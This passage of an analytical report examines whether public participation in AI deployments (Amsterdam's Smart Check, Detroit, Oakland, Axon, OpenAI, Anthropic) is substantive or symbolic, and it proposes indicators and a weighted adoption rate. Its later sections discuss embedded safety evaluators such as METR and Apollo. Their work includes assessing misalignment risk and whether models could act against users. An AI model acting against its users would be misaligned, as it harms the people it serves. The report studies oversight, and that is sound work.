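Public pressure did not always stop a deployment. Detroit renewed its contract despite months of protest, and Oakland approved its cameras while a former commissioner was suing the city, although the pressure probably helped to secure conditions. Pressure was also unnecessary for the smallest changes, since no campaign is known to have demanded Anthropic's disability principle. The table is skewed towards conflicts because journalists report on them, so it would miss a company that quietly dropped a product after talking with its advisers.

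Doubt inside the sponsor's organisation could also explain many of the same cases. Smith said in 2019 that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technical limits on body cameras, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Amsterdam's staff couldn't say for certain that their model didn't discriminate. OpenAI was struggling with age checks when it postponed adult mode. The drone case is an exception, because Smith showed no public doubt until his board was leaving.

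Participants persuade a sponsor more easily when it already has doubts, but their influence is then harder to prove. The Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, wrote that Axon's ethics board "led the company to temporarily abandon facial recognition". Smith has since attributed the pause to concerns about bias, accuracy and oversight. Both accounts can be true if he already half believed what the board told him. Influence that depends on doubt may also end when the doubt does, as seems to have happened at Axon once the technology improved.

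The six explanations overlap too much to tell apart with only 16 cases. For example, early decisions tend to be easy to change, and public pressure can create doubt. Even if each factor were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, so most have no case. On this evidence, ease of change best explains the small changes. Decisions to stop mostly came when a sponsor already had doubts or faced public pressure, and in Amsterdam both were true.

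### Requests to adjust and requests to refuse

Requests to adjust a system succeeded more often than requests not to use it. Participants or staff won adjustments in Amsterdam, Allegheny and Oakland, and at OpenAI and Anthropic. Amsterdam, Detroit and Oakland continued with their systems when people asked them to stop. Requests not to use a system appeared to succeed in Axon's two pauses and OpenAI's postponement, but each had other plausible causes.

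Some of this difference comes from the number of requests a group makes. If a sponsor has a 20% chance of accepting any given request, a group that proposes ten independent adjustments has an 89% chance of winning at least one, while a group that asks only for the system to stop has a 20% chance. Adjustments also don't always succeed. OpenAI refused to loosen its rule on tailored political messages, and there is no public record of what developers did with most of the failures that red teamers found.

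Even so, the pattern is probably real. In Amsterdam and Oakland, the sponsor was asked to stop and made an adjustment instead. An adjustment can protect people, as Oakland's limits on data sharing might. It also gives the sponsor evidence of having listened, which it can cite to people who don't know the original request was to stop.

One could reasonably call this ordinary disagreement rather than symbolic participation. Removing a variable rarely harms anybody who wasn't at the meeting, but refusing a system denies it to everyone who wanted it. Oakland's councilmembers, whom voters can remove, had heard from supporters of the cameras as well as from the commission. If any advisory group could stop a project, a sponsor that consulted five groups would need all five to agree.

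Pandey and Saxena reject the assumption behind this argument, that residents and the state meet as equals in a democracy. They argue that the state mainly watches, disciplines and imposes conditions on families whose poverty raises their risk score and Black residents under police surveillance. Consulting these people and then proceeding makes the harm look like something they consented to.

This objection is stronger in Allegheny than in Detroit. No affected family appears by name in the Allegheny documents, so the county can hardly claim to have heard those families and disagreed. Detroit's council represents a majority-Black city, and some residents wanted the police to have the software. The council's vote may still have been wrong, but it was public and opponents could have won it, so "symbolic" is a poor description.

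It therefore matters whether refusal had a real chance, and whether the people who chose to proceed were accountable to anyone. Oakland meets both conditions, since one committee deadlocked and the full council voted in public. Amsterdam does worse, because the welfare department proceeded in 2022 without asking the elected council to vote. The companies are the least accountable, since neither the people they consult nor the public can remove their managers.

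### Wider evidence from AI projects

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues, helps show whether these cases are unusual. They searched a large computing library and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design", then searched again with broader terms. They kept 80 papers that described designing an AI system with participatory techniques and left out those that only recommended or criticised participation. Two of the reviewers coded each project by why it involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part and how. On each of these four points, they judged whether the project consulted participants, included them, collaborated with them or gave them ownership of the process.

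A review of 80 projects describes the field as largely consultative. It doesn't report how many projects only consulted people, but the closest figure is that 57 of the 80 (71%) asked participants for preferences or values in a single engagement. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved throughout.

The review found no project that let participants rule out AI, but this is weak evidence about refusal, because a project that residents stopped in its first month would probably never have become a paper about designing an AI system. The review also found that only eight projects let participants help shape the system's scope and purpose. This is better evidence, because the selection rule did not exclude such projects.

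Newer reviews reach similar conclusions, but they rely partly on earlier work, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined recruitment in 37 projects, some taken from earlier reviews, including Delgado's. Most participation took place while developers were building datasets or after deployment, so it largely missed the decision about whether to build the system. Researchers usually did the recruiting, and papers often left out details of how they did it. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, write that most participatory AI ends up "performative", but they base this on earlier papers rather than a new count.

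### Wider evidence from environmental decisions

Research on environmental policy is older, and its findings are more positive. In *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, Beierle and Cayford (2001) analyzed 239 case studies selected from more than 1,800 published ones. All were from the United States since 1970 and had enough detail to judge the process and its results. Researchers scored each case on more than 100 features, usually as low, medium or high, and left the least certain scores out of the analysis. To check consistency, pairs of coders scored some cases separately and had to agree at least two thirds of the time.

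Of the 195 cases that could be scored on incorporating public values into decisions, 58% rated high and 15% low. That is much better than the AI cases, but the two are hard to compare. A high score means that the decision reflected participants' values, which could happen because the agency already shared them. Participants also resembled the wider population in only about a quarter of the cases with data.

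The format made a large difference. About half the cases were negotiations, mediations or other groups that sought consensus, and these did better on all five of the study's goals. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* reports that in the pair's 2002 book, over 90% of negotiations and mediations were rated highly successful overall, compared with less than a quarter of public meetings and hearings. Most AI consultations are more like hearings, so their modest results are roughly what we would expect from this research. But agencies may negotiate mainly with people who could otherwise block them in court, in which case the format partly reflects power that participants already had.

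Negotiators also sometimes succeeded by avoiding the hardest issues. Among 73 consensus-seeking cases that resolved a conflict, 36% did so partly because some parties were absent or had left, or because the group set certain issues aside. For example, federal regulators, businesses and environmental groups agreed on rules for cleaner petrol without consulting the drivers who would pay for it. The drivers were furious. AI sponsors similarly make agreement easier when they invite people to improve a system but not to question whether it should exist.

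*From Participation to Policy-Making*, a larger study by Challies, Newig and colleagues, analysed 307 environmental decisions, mostly in North America and Europe, and checked whether each binding decision matched what the participants had produced. In the preliminary results, the clearest predictor was how much the process used participants' knowledge. Most other features of the process, its output and its setting had no significant effect, which is a reason to be wary of any neat list of causes.

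That result fits Allegheny's call screeners, who knew the job better than the model's designers did. It doesn't fit the red-teaming events, where participants contributed plenty of knowledge but no known change followed. Challies and colleagues also found that officials were less likely to adopt recommendations when local interests conflicted with a wider benefit. Officials may react the same way to opposition to surveillance if they see it as one group objecting to something that keeps everyone safe.

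### Decisions that leave no record

Well-documented cases are unusual, and they were documented for different reasons. Beierle and Cayford found some bias toward successes in their collection, although it did not change their main conclusions. The National Academies warns that people who study participation may be inclined to favour it. Journalists are more likely to investigate when something has gone wrong. The AI cases come from researchers, journalists and sponsors' own announcements, so it is hard to say whether the table favours successes or failures.

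The largest gap in the evidence concerns private companies' launch decisions. After a public records request, Amsterdam gave reporters several versions of its model and data from real applications. A company has no comparable duty to reveal why it delayed a chatbot or what its advisers said about the delay. Confidentiality agreements like those of Axon's board can also hide successful objections.

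Public input may therefore have influenced decisions even where the table lists "None found". Developers may have fixed many of the faults that people found at DEF CON, and Meta's managers may have dropped ideas because of a forum. But the lack of a reported change isn't evidence of influence, and sponsors have more reason to publicise their responsiveness than to hide it. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes as small as a sentence. Another company that made a much larger change because of public input would probably have mentioned it, unless that meant admitting how close it had come to launching something harmful.

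## Indicators that participation is substantive or symbolic

Outsiders know what happened in Amsterdam because the city opened its records to reporters, which few sponsors do. Anyone judging a newer consultation has to rely on what the sponsor publishes and what participants are free to say. The ten indicators below suit that situation. They combine lessons from the cases above with several published proposals, and nobody has tested them as a set.

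Sponsors tend to publish attendance figures. In *Beyond the Façade*, van Geuns (2025) criticized evaluators for counting how many stakeholders a sponsor consulted and how many forums it held. He proposed asking whether participation led to material changes and shifted the authority to decide. The ten indicators exclude attendance for the same reason, since a sponsor can bring in many participants without letting any of them affect anything.

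### Before the process begins

| Indicator | Definition | Document that would show it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision | The invitation identifies the decision that participants can affect and the person who will make it | Terms of reference | The named official may only sign off a choice that others made |
| Early timing | Participants report before the sponsor signs contracts or announces a launch | Dated contracts and project plans | Managers can make up their minds before they sign anything |
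| Refusal in scope | Participants may recommend not deploying the system | Terms of reference, list of questions | The sponsor may allow the recommendation and intend to ignore it |
| Stopping condition | A test result, fixed in advance, obliges the sponsor to halt or delay | Dated test plan that names who can enforce it | The sponsor can choose a threshold that the system already meets |
| Independent funding and access to records | Someone other than the sponsor controls the participants' budget, and they can see internal plans and test results | Funding and access agreements | The funder may be an ally of the sponsor, or the records may omit what matters |
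| Right to publish | Participants can publish findings and dissent without the sponsor's approval | Contract or confidentiality agreement | The right is worth little to people who have seen nothing |

These six indicators are better evidence that participation is symbolic than that it is substantive. Participants almost certainly can't stop a system if the invitation rules out refusing it, but they may still lose when refusal is allowed, as opponents of Detroit's face recognition contract did.

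Timing is the easiest indicator to check when the sponsor is a public body, because its contracts and budgets are dated and often public. Companies usually don't publish theirs, so an outsider may have to rely on launch announcements and job advertisements.

Funding matters because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. But working unpaid doesn't guarantee independence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary.

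Some people affected by a system are never invited to participate. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) offers a simple way to check for this by comparing the groups that a policy document names with the people on its roster, its witnesses and its drafters. A county whose document mentions poor families throughout but whose roster includes none has what the paper calls a "standing gap". The check shows who was absent but not whether those present had any influence, so it works best as a supplement to the ten indicators.

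### After the process ends

| Indicator | Definition | Document that would show it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned reply | The sponsor answers each recommendation and explains its answer | A response printed beside the participants' own words | Staff may write the reasons after the decision, to fit it |
| Linked change | A new version of the system or its rules differs from the old one, and the sponsor identifies the input responsible | Change log and both versions | The sponsor can credit participants with a change it had already planned |
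| Costly adoption | The sponsor accepts a request that costs it money, time or control | Revised budget, contract or launch date | A lawsuit or a newspaper may have forced the change |
| Survival | The change is still in force a year later | Current version, plus a repeat of the original test | A rule can survive on paper while staff ignore it |

*To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site based on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, warns that even highly participatory processes often dissolve once a system launches, and that control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. This is one reason to check again after a year. An AI system keeps changing through new data and model updates, so later staff can undo what participants won without deciding to overrule them.

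The essay proposes measuring who makes binding decisions about a system as it develops instead. In Malawi, its author's team is building a voice-based system for reporting crises, in which community councils are supposed to oversee data practices, updates and deployment. Such oversight would be a stronger sign of influence than any surviving rule. However, travel, translation and payment for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, and the Malawi project is at an early stage.

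### Why a high adoption rate can hide low influence

The share of recommendations a sponsor adopts is a weak indicator of substantive participation because minor and major recommendations count equally. A sponsor could adopt 80% of them, including a larger font, but refuse to delay the launch. The share also includes changes the sponsor would have made anyway, which were probably common in Spain.

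A better measure gives each recommendation a weight:

weight = cost to the sponsor × chance that it was not already planned

The weighted adoption rate is the total weight of the adopted recommendations divided by the total weight of all recommendations. If the sponsor half adopts a recommendation, half its weight counts toward the adopted total.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to sort appointment requests by urgency and asks thirty patients to test it. They make ten recommendations, and the hospital adopts eight. Two outside raters score how burdensome each is to carry out, from 1 (a morning's work) to 10 (missing the launch date). They also use the hospital's earlier plans to estimate the chance that the hospital wasn't already planning the change.

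| Recommendation | Cost | Chance it was not planned | Weight | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the privacy notice | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | Yes |
| Use larger text | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Tell patients they are talking to a machine | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | Yes |
| Add a feedback form | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | Yes |
| Add a button to reach a person | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | Yes |
| Offer a second language | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | Yes |
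| Train reception staff | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Publish monthly error figures | 2 | 50% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Have a nurse check every request marked "not urgent" | 7 | 100% | 7.0 | No |
| Delay the launch until the chatbot passes an independent test | 10 | 100% | 10.0 | No |

The adopted recommendations have a combined weight of 3.0 out of 20.0 for all ten, so the weighted adoption rate is 15%. The hospital's press office could still truthfully announce an unweighted rate of 80%.

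Weighting by cost also keeps the rate from rising when one recommendation is split into several. If the hospital splits staff training into five separate recommendations, the unweighted rate rises to 12 out of 14, or 86%. The weighted rate stays at 15%, provided the five costs add up to the original one.

The result depends heavily on what the hospital had planned. If the raters learn that the supplier's contract did not include the button, the button's weight rises from 0.3 to 3.0 and the weighted rate from 15% to 25%. To help settle what was planned, the sponsor could deposit a dated list of planned changes with an outside body before the first session. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for AI evaluations in general, with stakeholders helping evaluators at the start to estimate what would happen without the evaluation. A sponsor could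 leave items off its list to look more responsive later, but its contracts and budgets might reveal the omissions.

The weighted rate has a worse flaw: it is higher when participants are timid and ask for less. If the patients had never asked for the nurse or the delay, the hospital would have scored 100% for doing the same things. The total weight of what it adopted would still have been 3.0, so it makes sense to publish that total next to the percentage. The total also protects the sponsor from a panel that pads its list with impossible demands, since these lower only the percentage.

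A change's cost to the sponsor doesn't measure its value to patients. Adding a second language is cheap, but it may determine whether someone who can't read English can use the service. Participants could rank their recommendations by importance before they hear the sponsor's reply, so that anyone could then check whether the sponsor adopted the top three. Estimating the costs still takes judgment, so two raters should score them separately and publish any disagreement.

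### Amsterdam and OpenAI

The next table applies the indicators to the Participation Council's work on Smart Check and to OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec. "Unknown" means public accounts don't settle the point.

| Indicator | Amsterdam's Smart Check | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision | Partly: the system was clear, but not which decision was open | Partly: the Spec was clear, but not which rules were open |
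| Early timing | Partly: before the pilot, but about two years into design | Yes, for the next revision of the Spec |
| Refusal in scope | No, though the council demanded it | No |
| Stopping condition | Partly: the pilot had criteria, but they did not bind the city | No |
| Independent funding and access to records | Unknown | Partly: OpenAI ran the study but published the data |
| Right to publish | Unknown, though a member spoke to reporters | Unknown |
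| Reasoned reply | Unknown: no reply has come to light | Partly: public reasons for some proposals |
| Linked change | Yes: developers removed age | Yes: a clarified rule on political content |
| Costly adoption | No in 2022, and the council's part in the later halt is uncertain | No: OpenAI rejected or deferred the larger changes |
| Survival | Apparently yes, until the system ended | Unknown since the rewrite of October 2026 |

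If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half, both cases start at 3.5 out of 10, because each has two "yes" and three "partly" entries. Amsterdam's three unknowns could raise its score to 6.5, and OpenAI's two could raise its to 5.5. These ranges overlap too much to rank the two cases. The indicators also show that both sponsors can point to a specific change that came from participants, but both refused the requests that would have burdened them most.

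Sponsors could easily resolve several of the unknowns. OpenAI could publish the terms its participants agreed to, and Amsterdam could publish whatever it wrote back to the council in 2022. Outsiders shouldn't count an unknown as a "no", but they can reasonably grow suspicious if a sponsor keeps declining a question it could answer in one sentence.

The weighted measure works less well on these cases. Suppose removing age was a 2-point burden for Amsterdam and had an 80% chance of being unplanned, while stopping the system would have been a 10-point burden and was certainly unplanned. The city's weighted rate in 2022 would be 1.6 out of 11.6, or 14%. It would rise to 100% after the halt in November 2023, although there is little evidence that the council's advice caused the halt.

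The measure fails here because a change can be unplanned and still be unrelated to the participants. A careful rater would also have to give participants less credit for the halt because it had other causes, but nobody knows how much less. The measure is more reliable for small changes made soon after a consultation than for a large one made twenty months later. There is not even a rough figure for OpenAI, because the accounts of its decisions cover only some of the proposals.

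### A ledger that links input to changes

The most detailed existing proposal tackles linked changes and survival together. In a February 2026 paper on making participation traceable, enforceable and paid, Mushkani designed a "Participation Ledger", a log that software can read and auditors can check. Mushkani's example is a workshop where residents use an image generator to picture a new waterfront promenade and notice that its images leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would work like this:

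1. A facilitator records the residents' complaint, along with their consent, their pay and any limits on how developers may reuse what they contributed.
2. The developers change the system and record the change, citing the complaint that prompted it.
3. The complaint becomes a repeatable test, with fixed prompts and a scoring guide that the residents defined.
4. The developers run the test on every new version and log the result.
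5. If a later version fails, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault.
6. The people who created the test earn credits, which the organisation can convert into payment.

The fourth step is probably the best idea in the proposal. It turns a complaint made in one afternoon into a check on every later release, so a change can't be dropped unnoticed when the staff who made it leave. The voucher comes close to a stopping condition that participants can enforce, but it works only if the organisation has agreed to honour it, through a contract or its own release controls. A city could require this of a supplier when it buys a system, but nobody could impose it on a company that sells directly to the public.

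No organisation is known to have used the ledger in a working service. Mushkani wrote a technical format for the entries and checked that sample entries fitted it. This shows that software can store the information, but not that developers would enter it honestly or that a city would honour a voucher. The paper proposes a sensible trial in which an independent reviewer would try to trace a contribution to a change and verify the test within a set time.

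The four urban AI projects that Mushkani reviewed lacked much of the information the ledger would need. Three only partly documented the links between contributions and changes, and the fourth did not document them at all. Only one project stated how it paid participants. Mushkani had co-written publications from at least three of the four, so even researchers who care about participation had not kept these records. Most companies probably do no better.

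The ledger records only what developers say they changed and whose input they say prompted it, so it can't settle a case like the housing department's button. Developers could also leave out the complaints they ignored. Mushkani suggests having community representatives co-sign the entries, which would help with omissions, but the representatives may know no more about the developers' earlier plans than anyone else. Mushkani also warns of surveillance, of people submitting poor tests to earn credits, and of organisations filling in every field without giving up any power.

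Mushkani's atlas of participatory AI projects lists the public evidence that different kinds of participation usually leave, such as workshop reports for joint design, and complaint channels and published responses for oversight. A reader can use it to decide which documents to ask for, though a workshop report is evidence that the workshop took place, not that anyone acted on it.

### The right to publish

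In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting expert evaluators work inside their offices, which led to detailed negotiations over the right to publish. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that such evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared for their trade secrets, but the same information can matter for judging how dangerous a model is, so the commercial and safety interests are hard to separate.

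METR's terms at Anthropic show how much an agreement can change. Anthropic could previously veto METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and wrote that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they had not changed any conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't block the team's reports, but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

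The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators freely shared their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They were allowed to disclose the redactions, and they listed which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. They could also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

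A reader therefore knows what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasons, so a simple "yes" for the right to publish can mislead. This is still far better than giving Anthropic a veto, because Anthropic could hide the evidence but couldn't hide that METR disagreed.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in some respects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, while Apollo Research sent six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally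 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights, meaning the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of one's work. Apollo has already needed them. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly leaving the team unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Safety researchers had said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

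Public testers of a chatbot already on sale, by contrast, see little more than a customer does, so there are few secrets to protect and anyone can try to repeat the failures they find. But public testers rarely negotiate terms as a group, and the organisers usually control the full results. When NIST did not publish the CAMLIS report, the participants had no known right to an official explanation. One of them wrote about it anyway, but a personal account has much less authority than a report in the sponsor's name.

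Advisers who see secret plans would benefit from having the same right as embedded evaluators to describe what they can't disclose. Axon's ethics board had to keep abandoned products secret permanently, so its members could hardly prove that they had stopped any. Under Apollo's terms, they might have been able to write, for example, that they had advised against four products, that Axon had dropped two, and that confidentiality prevented them from naming any. Such a statement would tell the public a good deal about the board's influence while revealing almost nothing to competitors.

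Embedded evaluators can't replace public participation, however well they negotiate. Companies choose them for their technical expertise, and nobody elected them or picked them by lottery. METR can judge whether a model speeds up AI research, but it has no special standing to say whether people on welfare should get a risk score.

### When sponsors learn the checklist

Sponsors can use any published set of indicators as a guide to what to produce. A company could name an unimportant decision, set a stopping condition that its system has already passed, and answer every recommendation with a short, polite reply written by a chatbot. It would then look better on the indicators than Amsterdam, which had a real argument with its critics.

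Pandey and Saxena take this worry further in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They argue that as long as an agency fixes its categories before anybody speaks, more sophisticated records fall into the same legibility trap and filter the same way "at a higher resolution". If they are right, even Mushkani's ledger could fail, because the objection that a city should not use an image generator to consult residents cannot be turned into a test, though a complaint about wheelchair paths easily can.

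One response is to record refusal as its own category. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publicly document demands for non-deployment and dissenting testimony. This would be a clear improvement in Allegheny County, where the public documents don't show whether any parent at the meetings opposed scoring families at all. It also costs very little, so a sponsor has little excuse for refusing.

A record of refusals could still omit most of what people meant. If Detroit had recorded Tawana Petty's testimony as "opposed to renewal: 1", it would have kept her position but dropped her argument about race. The record should therefore include participants' own words on any subject they raise. The sponsor should also list the people who declined to take part and, with their permission, publish their reasons. Most of the civil-rights advocates Axon invited stayed away, so minutes of the board's meetings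 would not have included their objections.

Recording refusals is necessary for judging a sponsor, but even a perfect record doesn't oblige the sponsor to act on it. Amsterdam had a written demand to stop and built the system anyway, and Oakland's council approved its cameras after a recorded vote against them. Pandey and Saxena accept this, so they also call for independently funded community reviewers and for yearly compliance reviews as a condition of continued use. Van Geuns goes further and wants affected communities to have the power to halt a deployment. That would make most of the ten indicators unnecessary, but it would also let one group decide for others who may want the system.

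Some indicators are much harder to fake than others, and outsiders should give those more weight. A sponsor can write a reasoned reply without changing its plans, but it can satisfy "costly adoption" only by giving something up. Even if sponsors did this just to meet the indicator, the checklist would have served its purpose.

A company could still cheat by adding an outrageous feature to its proposal, such as a chatbot that reports users' moods to advertisers, and then letting the panel win its removal. The company would appear to give up something valuable even though it never meant to launch the feature. Dated plans from before the consultation are the best protection against this too, because a feature that first appears in the panel's briefing, with no budget or engineers, was probably added so the company could give it up.
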